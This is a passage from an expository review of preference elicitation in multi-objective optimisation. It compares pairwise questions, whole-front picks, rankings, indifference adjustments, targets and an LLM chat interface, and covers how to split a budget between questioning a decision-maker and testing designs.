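E-NAUTILUS users spent the most time, about 16 minutes on average against 14 for each of the other methods, including the time spent on the researchers' questions. But they reported the least effort, frustration and tiredness. On a seven-point scale, they rated their effort at 3.8, while users of the reference point method rated theirs at 4.6. People seem to struggle with naming a desired level.

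NIMBUS users were the most frustrated, and 43% of them restarted at least once. But they were also the most satisfied with their final solution and the most convinced that they had found the best one. The researchers concluded that E-NAUTILUS suits the early stage, when people are exploring options and learning what they want, and that NIMBUS suits the later stage, when they are fine-tuning a choice.

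Using one method and then the other seems reasonable, but no group did so, and the combination remains untested. The students had no real stake in the decision, and the researchers analysed the students' comments on their solutions without checking how good the solutions were.

The finding is relevant to front queries because E-NAUTILUS is the only one of the three methods in which people pick from a set. People found picking repeatedly from a few points less tiring than using the other two methods, even though it took longer. But a front query shows many more points, and every move between them means giving something up, which no step in E-NAUTILUS required.

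A system can spare people that effort by not showing them the front. Song, Gebhardt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* that people find objective values hard to interpret. Their system arranges virtual windows around a person wearing a headset, using five objectives such as neck strain and ease of reach. The person drags one to three windows to better places. The system works out which objectives those moves improved, searches the front giving those objectives priority, and adopts the layout closest to the person's changes.

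Twelve people tried the new system and two alternatives, which were moving everything by hand and using a version that searched the front without priorities. They moved fewer windows with the new system than with either alternative. Scores on a standard questionnaire about perceived workload did not differ significantly among the three methods, but a study of 12 people could easily have missed a modest difference.

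### Is a pick from a front as reliable as a pick from a pair?

Yang and colleagues' simulations assume that people judge many options at once as accurately as they compare pairs, and that the two tasks take equal work. Experiments with people give reasons to doubt both assumptions, but don't show how large the errors are.

In the earlier laptop example, a pick from all nine revealed about as much as 1.8 of the best pairs at $T = 0.2$, about three for a careful buyer and 1.2 for an erratic one. If picking takes longer than judging that many pairs, pairs reveal more per minute. In Ou and colleagues' experiment, ranking four versions took 1.7 times as long as judging a pair for the summaries and three times as long for the photos. Picking one favourite should take less time than ranking, and a plotted curve is easier to scan than four paragraphs, so front queries with two objectives could well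 reveal more per minute than pairs. With six objectives, that second advantage disappears because there is no simple curve to scan.

Besides random error, adding an option can change which of the others people choose, which psychologists call a context effect (Gaudeul and Crosetto, 2019). The best-known is the attraction effect. If a shop offers laptops at (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5), adding a third at (0.3, 0.6) tends to draw buyers towards the first, which is clearly better than the new one. Showing only the front avoids this effect because a front contains no dominated options, but the effect can return if the chart also plots dominated designs, as some trade-off diagrams do. *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects* mentions earlier work that used scatterplots to counter the effect, perhaps because they make the dominated option easy to spot.

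Front queries are still subject to another context effect, the compromise effect, which draws people to options in the middle of a range. If the effect shifts our buyer's choice one step towards the centre, they will pick (0.4, 0.6), and a method that trusts the pick will recommend that laptop, with a regret of 0.14. Repeating the query doesn't help if the same display causes the same shift, because averaging reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. Pairwise comparisons can't produce this error because a pair has no middle option.

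Liu and Trueblood note a long-standing view that such effects arise because people construct their preferences as they choose, and so should fade once preferences are stable. On that view, the risk is greatest when someone first sees a front, which is the only time they choose under the one-pick method.

Seeing the whole range could also make people more reliable. Of the 64 students who used E-NAUTILUS, 44 said that some solutions surprised them, for instance because improving the economy did so much damage to the environment. Someone who answers pairwise questions without seeing the range may answer carefully but with a wrong idea of what is attainable. Their preferences might change after they see the front, and a method that assumes fixed weights would treat the change as noise.

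None of these experiments had people judge the same Pareto front both through pairwise comparisons and by viewing it whole. Ou and colleagues varied the number of options but did not use a front. Oprean and colleagues had people search for a front but did not compare ways of asking about it. Song and colleagues used a front but did not show it to anyone.

A direct test would need only two objectives and a known curve. Researchers could tell each participant which trade-off to aim for and pay them by how close they came, much as Oprean and colleagues did. Half the questions would show a pair of points and half the whole curve, in mixed order. From the answers, the researchers could estimate a separate temperature for each kind of question and check for any bias towards the middle. They could also time the answers to test whether picking a point from the curve really takes no more work than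 choosing between two.

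## Which questions lie between a pair and the whole front?

A pairwise comparison shows our laptop buyer two laptops, and a front query shows all nine. Other questions show three or four laptops, or only one, or ask the buyer to describe a laptop that nobody has built. All these questions differ in how much the buyer has to read, how hard the judgement is, and what a method can learn from the answer.

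### Picking the best of a few

In Steuer and Choo's 1983 method, the user repeatedly picks a favourite from a small sample of the front, with each sample drawn from a narrower region than the last. According to Ceyhan, the computer makes a sample by drawing sets of Chebyshev weights and finding the best point on the front for each set.

Suppose the first sample is (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2). For our buyer, whose weights are 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on battery life, these have utilities of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.29. The buyer picks the balanced laptop, although their true favourite, (0.3, 0.7), is closer to the first laptop. If the next sample covers the middle half of the range, with speed weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the favourite is right at its edge. If it covers the middle third, it excludes the favourite. Hakanen and Knowles worried that narrowing the range would trap people who change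 their minds, but it can also exclude the favourite of a buyer whose preferences stay the same and who makes no mistakes.

A method that keeps a posterior avoids this trap, because a pick makes some weights less likely without ruling them out. It also needs a rule for choosing which few options to show. EUBO, the rule from Lin and colleagues, extends directly from pairs to sets of $q$ options. The general version, which a 2023 paper analysed, goes by the name qEUBO. It shows the set with the highest value of

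$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i=1,\dots,q} U(y_i)\Big].$$

The table applies it to our buyer after their first answer, when they have preferred (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3).

| Laptops shown | Speeds of the best set | Expected utility of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.787 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.883 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.921 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.950 |

For a buyer who makes no errors, the pair is worth 0.096 and the set of four is worth 0.163. With $T = 0.2$, those values fall to 0.045 and 0.062, since the buyer often confuses neighbouring laptops. The set of four is then worth about 1.4 times as much as the pair, so it is the better question only if it takes less than about 1.4 times as long to answer. The four-option version of EUBO that lost to Yang and colleagues' trade-off curves also used a weaker model of the front.

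### Ranking and sorting

Someone who has looked at four laptops could rank them all instead of naming only the best. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) compares four ways of asking, each of which starts with two items and adds one new item per question.

- In the pairwise version, the person compares the new item with the previous winner.
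- In the ranking version, they slot it into a sorted list of everything they have seen so far.
- In the clustering version, they name one best item and sort the rest into groups, such as good and bad.
- In the top-rank version, they order only the best few and leave the others in one group.

Suppose our buyer has seen five laptops, with speeds of 0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, in that order. The pairwise version gives four results, as does the ranking if we count only neighbours in the list. But from the ranking we also learn whether the last laptop beats (0.5, 0.5), while from the pairwise version we know only that it lost to (0.3, 0.7). Sorting the same laptops into a best one, two good ones and two bad ones gives six results, because the best beats both good ones and each good one beats both bad ones.

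In simulations with five objectives, averaged over 100 runs, all three richer question types led to better choices than pairwise questions, especially when the simulated people made large errors. Ranking generally did best, though with large errors its lead over the other two was not significant. The methods were compared by number of questions, but a ranking question gets longer as the list grows. The simulated person also judged every item afresh each time, so the ranking method collected more comparisons between the same items. Zintgraf and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the advantage, because the richer questions also led to a higher final utility, but the extra data could have raised that too.

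Their study with people instead gave each participant one minute per method. Fifty participants recruited online chose between job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. A short description told them whose preferences to act on, so the researchers could score each choice. Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions in the minute but 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions, and all three methods reached similar utility. A ranking question seems to have revealed more than a pairwise one but taken proportionally longer.

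People still liked ranking best, although they complained about the effort slightly more often than with the other questions. Clustering was the least popular, which surprised the researchers. People most often felt that the algorithm understood them when they made pairwise comparisons.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the tool to choose among 75 efficient traffic-light settings evaluated on 11 objectives, mostly delays and queue lengths.

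| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First method | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise questions | 22 in 4 min 6 s | 20 in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking questions | 8 in 1 min 43 s | 12 in 6 min 14 s |
| Preferred method | Ranking | Ranking |

Both experts spent longer on whichever method came first, so we can't learn much about the methods from the times. They ended up with the same setting using ranking and different settings using pairwise comparisons. With only two people, we can't tell whether ranking was more reliable or whether the experts wanted different things and ranking hid the difference.

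The simplest way to sort options is to give each one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) use these ratings early to separate good items from bad ones and pairwise comparisons later to order the good ones. They choose each question by its value relative to its cost.

### Adjusting one laptop until two feel equal

In an indifference adjustment, a person sees two options and changes one objective of one option until they like both equally. Suppose a second buyer's utility is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on battery life. They see laptops with scores of (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) and prefer the first. A pairwise comparison would end there, but in an indifference adjustment they then raise the second laptop's battery score until they like both equally, at 0.557.

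In Burnat's model, if the person changes objective $k$ of option $B$ by $\delta$ to match option $A$, then

$$w \cdot (A - B) = w_k\,\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is 0.457, and the only weights that fit are 0.3 and 0.7. So one error-free adjustment gives the exact weights for two objectives, while a pairwise comparison gives at most one bit of information.

Real adjustments contain errors. If the reported $\delta$ is typically off by 0.18, as in Burnat's simulations, this answer would place the weight on speed between about 0.17 and 0.40. The same error would overwhelm the answer for two neighbouring laptops, because the expected adjustment there is much smaller. Burnat gives the information from an adjustment as one over the error variance, whatever the two options are, but this measures how precisely we learn $\delta$. For learning the ratio of the weights, asking about the two ends of the range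 is 64 times as informative as asking about two neighbours, the same factor as for pairwise comparisons.

The formula also depends heavily on the utility being a weighted sum. Our original buyer has the same weights but a Chebyshev utility. When asked to make (0.5, 0.5) as good as (0.3, 0.7) by adjusting its battery score, this buyer raises the score to 0.7, since speed beyond what they need is worth nothing to them. The formula then gives speed a weight of zero, and a method that uses that weight would recommend the slowest laptop, with a regret of 0.67. If we had asked the buyer to adjust the speed instead, they would have had no answer, because no amount of speed makes up for the missing battery life. Burnat lists the Chebyshev utility as a priority for later work.

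Burnat cites a 2025 experiment, run by a team that included Burnat, in which 83 roofing professionals needed only about 15% more time and mental effort for an adjustment than for a pairwise comparison. This is the only measurement available, but if it holds elsewhere, adjustments reveal a lot for the effort they take. The participants were judging options in their own trade, though, and a first-time laptop buyer may find it harder to say how much battery life a faster processor is worth.

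Choosing between two options and matching them may also bring out different preferences. Branke, Corrente and colleagues (2015) point to psychological experiments in which the two tasks turned out to differ. If so, a method that combines both kinds of answer could fit one set of weights to two slightly different sets of preferences. Burnat's simulations don't include that problem, yet using only adjustments led to the same average regret as using only comparisons on all four test problems, so the richer answers made no visible difference there.

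### Naming what to improve

Ozaki and colleagues also let the person look at one outcome and name the objective that most needs improving, which they call an improvement request. With a Chebyshev utility, the person should name the objective with the smallest ratio of score to weight.

Our buyer looks at a laptop at (0.45, 0.55) and asks for more battery life, which means that their weight on speed is below 0.45. They ask for more speed when shown (0.25, 0.75) and more battery life when shown (0.35, 0.65), which leaves only one of our nine weightings, (0.3, 0.7). Three pairwise comparisons could also narrow the nine weightings to one, but the buyer would have to look at six laptops instead of three. The advantage of requests grows with the number of objectives, because the buyer can ask for more of any one of them. With ten objectives, a request can give up to 3.3 bits, and the buyer reads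 half as many numbers as in a pairwise comparison.

The question's usefulness depends on the assumption behind it. A buyer whose utility is a weighted sum would name battery life for every laptop, because it has the larger weight. The answer would then identify only the most important objective.

Ozaki and colleagues treat a request as information about the gradient, which is how fast the utility rises as each objective improves. For a Chebyshev utility, that rate is more than 1 for the limiting objective and 0 for all the others, even those close to becoming the limit. At the noise level in the experiments, a simulated person therefore names the right objective more than 99.9% of the time. A real buyer looking at a laptop that almost suits them would be much less sure.

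Each round of those experiments supplied one comparison and one request. With ten objectives, the error in the weights fell to about 0.1 within a few tens of rounds. The whole method found good designs faster than Astudillo and Frazier's, which used only the comparisons, partly because it received an extra answer in each round.

### Stating a target

A person can also describe the outcome they want. The computer then looks for the point on the front that comes closest, usually by making the worst shortfall as small as possible. In its simplest form, with a target $r$, it solves

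$$\max_{y}\; \min_j\, (y_j - r_j),$$

with the same tie-breaker as for the Chebyshev utility. Andrzej Wierzbicki set out this approach in 1982.

If our buyer asks for (0.5, 0.9), which nobody can build, the computer returns (0.3, 0.7), which falls short by 0.2 on both objectives. If they ask for only (0.2, 0.6), they get the same laptop, which beats the target by 0.1 on both. So a target gives a direction, and the person doesn't need to know what is attainable, but they do need to express the right balance between the objectives. A buyer who simply wants as much as possible might ask for (0.8, 0.8) and get (0.5, 0.5), which has a regret of 0.29 for our buyer.

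Setting a target requires no reading, since the screen can be blank, but students in the Malaga experiment rated it as more effort than picking from a few points. The software in Ceyhan's comparison reduces the risk from a badly chosen target by also showing the results of shifting it slightly along each objective, and the person can then revise it. The method doesn't build a model of the person's preferences across targets, so it can't average out a careless answer.

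### Pairs first, then a short menu

Pairwise questions and menus can also complement each other. In *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025) ask pairwise questions first, then show a short menu of designs. They model utility with a Gaussian process, which assumes no particular formula, and use EUBO to choose pairs from outcomes that real designs can reach. They choose the menu by the same criterion as qEUBO, picking the set of designs that maximizes the expected utility of its best member, given the uncertainty that remains after the answers.

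Choosing a menu all at once is slow, so the method adds one design at a time and keeps the earlier ones fixed. After our buyer's first answer, it would add the laptops with speeds of 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, in that order, which together make the best possible set of four. A general theorem guarantees that this shortcut reaches at least 63% of the value of the best menu.

A short menu can also reduce the regret caused by people's mistakes. With $T = 0.2$, our buyer would have an average regret of 0.10 when picking from those four laptops and 0.16 when picking from all nine, because a longer list has more bad options to pick by accident. Giving the buyer the method's single best guess, (0.4, 0.6), would lead to an average regret of 0.14.

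Huber and colleagues tested the method with simulated people on four problems. Each run began with random comparisons, followed by 50 chosen ones.

| Problem | Objectives | Random comparisons | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ7 | 3 | 12 | 62 |
| DTLZ2 | 6 | 20 | 70 |
| WFG3 | 9 | 30 | 80 |
| Car cab design | 9 | 16 | 66 |

One version of the method first approximated the whole front with an evolutionary algorithm, then asked only about points from it. The other searched for good designs as it asked questions. Computing the front first worked better only with three objectives. With more, that version improved quickly at first but then stopped, because even a population of 1,500 points, refined over 2,500 generations, was too sparse to include the design the person wanted. The other version kept refining its search around the designs the person liked.

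Menus of 4 or 16 designs generally led to lower regret than a single recommendation. The gain was largest after few questions or when the simulated people made errors, and it shrank as the menu grew. These results assume that the person always picks the best design on the menu, even if they made mistakes in the comparisons. This assumption is generous, since a menu of 16 designs with nine objectives contains 144 numbers.

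If more is always better and one outcome dominates another, we know which one a person prefers without asking. Huber and colleagues added 64 invented pairs of this kind to the data, which modestly improved the results. Zintgraf and colleagues similarly compare each item with two imaginary ones, one best and one worst on every objective.

### Choosing between two whole fronts

Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning*, show people two complete fronts and ask which one they prefer. (Giovannelli and colleagues, who studied knees, are a different team.) They work on machine learning software that returns a front of models instead of a single model. Training a neural network for longer makes it more accurate but uses more energy, so each set of training settings produces its own front, a curve of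 accuracy against energy. To choose the settings, someone has to say what makes one curve better than another.

Formulas such as hypervolume can score a curve, but few users know which formula matches what they want. The method therefore draws random settings, shows the user pairs of the resulting curves, and learns a score from the answers. It represents each curve as a list of numbers and finds weights for those numbers that reproduce the user's choices. A standard optimiser then looks for the settings with the highest score.

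The simulated users judged curves by one of four formulas and made no errors. They compared all 28 pairs of eight curves, and the optimiser then tried 30 settings on each of 32 datasets.

| What the user wanted | Learned from comparisons | User names the right formula | User names a wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hypervolume (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.52 to 0.77 |
| Even spacing (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
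| Wide range (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.19 to 0.23 |
| Closeness to an ideal point (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 to 0.47 |

The learned score did almost as well as the right formula and usually much better than a wrong one. Using up to 140 comparisons instead of 28 changed the results little.

The answers show which curve a person would like to choose from, but not which point they want. Suppose the laptop maker offers a line with speeds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, or another with speeds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A shop that serves all kinds of customers would probably take the first line. Our buyer, who needs one laptop, would take the second, but the maker still wouldn't know which of the three to deliver. The buyer also has to find a favourite in each line before comparing them, so each question takes at least as much looking as two front queries. Giovanelli and colleagues limit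 the method to two objectives in practice, because they consider it infeasible to show people fronts with more.

### Asking in words

ParetoChat, which Ceyhan presented in October 2026, lets people say what they want in ordinary language. A large language model translates each message for a conventional solver and explains the solution. It turns "Find a solution that balances both objectives" into a weighted sum with equal weights, "Somewhere around 30 minutes" into a target, and "Is there anything in between?" into a search limited to the region between two earlier solutions. Our buyer could say "a bit more battery life, please" without choosing a number, but the language model would then have to choose one.

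To evaluate it, Ceyhan had another language model play the decision-maker. This model could look up a preference score for any solution it had seen, but it had no access to the formula behind the scores, so it had to discover its preferences by exploring. It could make up to 15 requests. The competing methods were target-setting and NIMBUS, both of which the Malaga students also used. The table gives the results for problems of choosing items to pack within a weight limit, when the hidden preferences were a weighted sum. The gap is the shortfall from the best point on the front, as a percentage of the distance between the best and worst points. Each figure is an average over 30 runs.

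| Objectives | ParetoChat | Target-setting | NIMBUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% after 5.3 solutions | 2.8% after 13.3 | 1.0% after 14.0 |
| 3 | 4.2% after 6.1 solutions | 1.6% after 18.1 | 6.4% after 17.8 |
| 4 | 6.5% after 5.6 solutions | 1.6% after 19.5 | 6.2% after 14.8 |

The artificial user looked at far fewer solutions with ParetoChat than with the other two methods, partly because those can return several per request. When the hidden preferences followed a curved formula instead, ParetoChat had the largest gap on every problem. Telling the artificial user to keep going for at least 15 rounds cut the gap from 4.2% to 1.7% with three objectives and from 6.5% to 3.6% with four, but the user then viewed about 11 solutions. ParetoChat's computing took about five minutes per session, compared with about half a minute for the other methods on these problems.

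Gemini 2.5 Pro both simulated the user and interpreted the user's messages. A model may interpret its own messages more accurately than a person's, so I expect the translation to go wrong more often with real users.

ParetoChat did make a mistake in a case study at the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, where Ceyhan works. The task was to assign orders to couriers while keeping down delivery delays, pickup delays and the time couriers spend travelling to pickups. For one city, seven short requests were enough to find the extremes and several compromises between them. For another, the user asked three times for the smallest possible delivery delay, and each time the chatbot chose a weighted sum that still gave some weight to the other two objectives. It put delivery delay strictly first only when the user named the technical method, which is knowledge that ParetoChat should make unnecessary.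 The mistake was easy to spot because ParetoChat shows the settings it has chosen, but a user has to understand those settings to correct them.

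## How should effort be divided between asking and computing?

One budget often covers both testing designs and questioning the decision-maker, and spending too much on either wastes it. Suppose the laptop maker can deliver only a design it has built. If it builds all nine but asks the buyer nothing, it delivers the balanced laptop, with the average regret of 0.28 we saw earlier. If it learns our buyer's weights exactly but builds only the two end designs and the middle one, it delivers the same laptop, with a regret of 0.29.

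Most methods fix the split in advance. Astudillo and Frazier ask about one pair before every test. Yang and colleagues alternate one question with one test, although each test trains at least 20 models and a question takes someone a few seconds. A fixed schedule can't suit every problem, because the value of another answer depends on how much is already known about the person and the designs.

### The value-per-cost rule

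Ungredda and Branke let the method decide at each step. A test costs $c_f$ and a question costs $c_s$, both paid from the same budget. For each possible action $a$, the method computes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{best expected utility after } a\big] - \text{best expected utility now}}{\text{cost of } a}$$

and takes the action with the highest value. The numerator is the knowledge gradient, which earlier served to choose between questions. Here it also applies to tests. For a test, the method simulates 50 plausible results from the surrogates and finds the best recommendation after each. For a pair, it does the same for the two possible answers.

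*Multi-Information Source Optimization* (2016) had already divided value by cost to choose between several ways of measuring a design. Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026) explain in *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* that subtracting the cost instead works badly with a fixed budget, because it can favour an expensive action with a large gain over several cheap ones that would achieve more for the same total cost.

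Here is one such choice, with an invented prototype and prices. Our buyer has preferred (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3), and the maker would now recommend (0.4, 0.6), with an expected utility of 0.787. The maker could spend \$1,000 on another session in which the buyer compares (0.4, 0.6) with (0.2, 0.8), or \$2,000 on a prototype laptop with a speed of 0.4 and an experimental battery that is equally likely to score 0.8 or 0.4. If the battery scores 0.8, the new laptop has an expected utility of 0.943. If it scores 0.4, the maker still has (0.4, 0.6). The prototype's expected gain is therefore half of 0.943 − 0.787, or 0.078.

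| | Expected gain | Cost | Gain per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask now | 0.045 | $1,000 | **0.045** |
| Build now | 0.078 | $2,000 | 0.039 |
| Ask again, if the buyer picks (0.4, 0.6) | 0.020 at most | $1,000 | 0.020 |
| Build, if the buyer picks (0.4, 0.6) | 0.056 | $2,000 | **0.028** |

The maker should ask first and then build the prototype. The buyer's answer suggests that they want more speed than the maker had thought. This lowers the value of the better battery, but it lowers the value of further questions even more. If a session also cost $2,000, the maker should build the prototype straight away.

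The rule considers only the next question. It assigns a question zero value if the maker would recommend the same laptop after either answer, even if two such answers in a row would change the recommendation. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that looking one step ahead can be arbitrarily worse than planning further, though planning further is hard to compute.

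The rule also has no stopping condition, so as long as some action has a positive value, it keeps spending until the budget runs out. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) suggests using the expected gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If we can express utility in money, the stopping point is clear, because the value of information is the most a rational decision-maker should pay for the data (*Optimal design of observational studies*, 2016). The maker should stop when every remaining question and prototype costs more than its expected gain. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach to the cost of tests, borrowing from an economics problem about which closed boxes to open when each costs something to open and contains an unknown prize.

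### What changed the best number of questions?

Ungredda and Branke tested the rule on a problem with two design variables and two objectives, each of which is best at a different point. They made three versions with the two points progressively further apart, which widens the Pareto front. The budget was 30 units, and they repeated each experiment 200 times. Simulated people with Chebyshev utilities compared pairs of designs that the method had already tested, without error.

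There were three rival methods, each of which asked a number of questions fixed in advance:

- One asked about random pairs at regular intervals.
- One spent the first part of the budget on tests and the rest on questions about random pairs.
- One asked at regular intervals but chose its pairs by their expected gain.

With the narrowest front, using about four of the 30 actions for questions gave the best result. Wider fronts needed more questions, because different people's preferred designs are then further apart and knowing the person's preferences matters more. The adaptive rule found a suitable number by itself and did at least as well as its rivals did with their best fixed number. Ungredda and Branke conclude that it beat them, but in their results section they describe its performance as similar to that of the third rival at its best.

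The choice of pairs mattered more than the timing of the questions. Choosing pairs by expected gain clearly beat choosing them at random, while spreading random pairs through the search was only slightly better than leaving them to the end.

These experiments don't show how the best number of questions changes when a question uses more or less of the budget than a test, because each always uses one unit. That is unrealistic for the problems these methods are meant for, where a test may take 20 hours and an answer 10 seconds. Ungredda and Branke leave the unequal case to future work, and the best evidence on it comes from Haltia and colleagues, described below.

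### QUIVER's three-way choice

Burnat's QUIVER adds a third action, the indifference adjustment, in which the person changes one option until it is as good as another. At each step, QUIVER selects a design test, a comparison or an adjustment. In the experiments, a test used 5 units of a 500-unit budget, a comparison 1 and an adjustment 1.15. The simulated people had weighted-sum utilities.

The table shows the average regret for QUIVER and for versions of it that could do only some of these things. The problems are standard test functions with three objectives. DTLZ2 is fairly easy, and WFG9 is designed to mislead a search.

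| Problem | Tests only | Learning from comparisons only | Learning from adjustments only | QUIVER | Comparisons as a share of QUIVER's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80% |
| WFG4 | 2.43 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.14 | 74% |
| WFG9 | 3.77 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 2.82 | 65% |

QUIVER had the lowest regret on both hard problems, and it used more adjustments as the problems got harder, up to 35% on WFG9. Burnat describes the WFG9 result as a 25% improvement. But each figure averages only five runs, and on WFG9 the standard deviation was 1.4 for QUIVER and 1.5 for the two versions that learned from a single kind of question, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The results table also omits the two most relevant baselines, one that cycled through the three actions on a fixed schedule and one that chose them at random.

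QUIVER asked an average of 36 questions on every problem, including a five-objective version of DTLZ2, and used about 92% of its budget on tests. Only the mix of questions changed. So the experiment is some evidence about which question to ask, but very little about how to divide a budget between asking and testing.

The test problems may be one reason. DTLZ2 and WFG4 have fronts that bend inward, where a weighted-sum utility is always highest at a corner, so the questions only have to identify which of three corners is best.

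When Burnat raised the effort assigned to an adjustment from one to three times that of a comparison, the share of questions on DTLZ2 that were adjustments fell from 23% to 10%. Burnat infers that an adjustment gives about twice as much information as a comparison. But if it did, QUIVER should nearly always have chosen adjustments when the two took equal effort, and it chose them only 23% of the time. An independent paper, *Reducing Sample Size Requirements by Extending Discrete Choice Experiments to Indifference Elicitation*, found using synthetic data that asking for indifference points instead of choices cut the required sample about tenfold. On that estimate, an adjustment would be the better question even if it took several times as long.

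A further experiment simulated fatigue by raising the penalty for adjustments each time QUIVER used one. With the strongest fatigue, adjustments fell from 99 to 38, comparisons fell from 60 to 32, and regret rose from 0 to 0.14. The setting without fatigue should match the main experiment on the same problem, but it used 159 questions, mostly adjustments, while the main experiment used 36. Burnat doesn't explain the difference.

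### Does dividing by cost make the scores comparable?

QUIVER scores a question by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the weights, and a test by how much it should raise expected utility. It then divides each score by the cost of that question or test and picks the option with the higher result. Burnat argues that the comparison is fair because both scores are proxies for lower regret.

Dividing by cost doesn't solve the problem, because one score is then in units of information per dollar and the other in utility per dollar. In the laptop example, asking the buyer to compare (0.4, 0.6) with (0.2, 0.8) gives 0.28 bits per \$1,000, and the prototype gives 0.039 of utility per \$1,000, so the question scores seven times as high. If the maker grades laptops from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, with the noise in the buyer's choices scaled to match, nothing about the laptops or the buyer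 changes. The question still gives 0.28 bits, but the prototype now gives 3.9 of utility per \$1,000 and scores 14 times as high as the question.

With Ungredda and Branke's rule, both gains would grow a hundredfold and the decision would stay the same. Uncertainty can also fall without any effect on the recommendation, so even a fixed exchange rate between bits and utility would give credit to answers that change nothing. The mixed scores are less of a problem when QUIVER chooses between comparisons and adjustments, since it measures both in bits. (Adjustments have a continuous answer, which would inflate their score, so Burnat first sorts the answers into 15 bins.)

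QUIVER's score can also undervalue a test whose result is uncertain. The score is the expected utility of the best candidate minus that of the best design so far, or zero if the difference is negative. Before anyone builds it, the laptop with the experimental battery has an expected utility of 0.76, below the best design's 0.787, so the prototype scores zero even though it has an even chance of becoming the best laptop in the range. Burnat lists a better estimate of the value of tests as future work.

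### Asking an expert instead of running a test

In the methods so far, the person knows what they want, and tests show what the designs can do. Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization, by Haltia and colleagues, instead takes the utility function as known and asks an expert which of two untested designs would perform better. An experienced laptop engineer might look at two blueprints and say that the first will turn out better, without being able to predict its scores. The method treats the answer as noisy evidence about the designs and uses it to update the same surrogate model that it fits to test results. It then runs another test or asks for another comparison, whichever offers more value per unit of cost, with both values measured in utility.

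They ran the combined method on four standard test functions, two with two objectives, with a budget of 150 units and no data at the start. Each test used 5 units and each comparison used 1. The simulated expert's answers came from the true utility of each design plus a little noise. With weighted-sum utilities, the combined method matched or beat versions that used only tests or only comparisons. On a function with six design variables, it reached 98% of the best possible utility, compared with 93% for tests alone and 87% for comparisons alone.

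They also varied the prices on the same function, which shows how the best split depends on them. The numbers of comparisons and tests below are approximate, calculated from the reported shares of the budget.

| Price of a test ÷ price of a comparison | Budget spent on comparisons | Comparisons | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 150 |
| 1 | 3% | 4 | 146 |
| 2 | 13% | 20 | 65 |
| 5 | 30% | 45 | 21 |
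| 10 | 36% | 54 | 10 |
| 20 | 41% | 62 | 4 |

As tests get more expensive, the share of the budget spent on comparisons levels off. Each new answer helps less than the last, and comparisons alone can't locate the best design precisely, so even very expensive tests are worth some of the budget.

At the 5-to-1 price ratio, comparisons took up about 95% of the first quarter of the budget and 4% of the last quarter. The one-pick method did best when it asked its single question late in the search, because that question needed an accurate predicted front. An expert can give opinions about blueprints without a front, and those opinions are most useful before there are any test results.

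When the expert's answers were much noisier, comparisons took only 31% of the first quarter. The final design was worse with moderate noise than with more noise. Haltia and colleagues suggest that the one-step rule still assigned some value to moderately noisy answers midway through and kept requesting comparisons, whereas it stopped requesting them sooner when the answers were noisier.

The method does much worse with a Chebyshev utility, where it relies on an approximation. It reached 86% and 78% of the best utility on the two problems, while testing designs at random reached 89% and 91%. The runs varied widely, but this is a poor result for a method meant to fall back on ordinary testing when comparisons don't help.

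A real expert could also be consistently wrong. If our engineer always overrates thick laptops, their answers to further questions would repeat the mistake, and the method would treat it as random noise. Haltia and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to model the gap between what experts believe and what is true. They also leave the case of an unknown utility function for later. In that case, an expert's answer about two blueprints would depend on both what they expect and what they like, and the method would have to separate the two.

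### When a front query repays its cost

The same rule tells us when to show a whole front instead of a pair. Let $G$ be the expected gain from a question and $c$ its cost, which includes the person's time and any computing done only for that question. The front is the better choice when

$$\frac{G_{\text{front}}}{G_{\text{pair}}} > \frac{c_{\text{front}}}{c_{\text{pair}}}.$$

If choosing from a whole front takes three times as long as comparing a pair, and nothing else takes any effort, showing the front is better only if the answer is more than three times as valuable.

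After our buyer's first answer, with $T = 0.2$, a pick from all nine laptops has an expected gain of 0.072, compared with about 0.046 for the best pairs. Showing the whole front therefore gains more per unit of time only if it takes less than about 1.6 times as long as showing a pair. This is close to the ratio of 1.8 that we found earlier by counting bits before the first answer.

Zhao and colleagues timed 408 people online as they ranked hotels described by four features, such as price and guest rating. By their fitted lines, comparing two hotels takes about 10.7 seconds and choosing the best of ten takes about 33.6 seconds, a ratio of 3.1. If our buyer took the same times, the pair would be the better question at $T = 0.2$. For a very careful buyer, with $T$ at 0.05 or below, the front gives about three times as many bits as the pair, so it would roughly break even.

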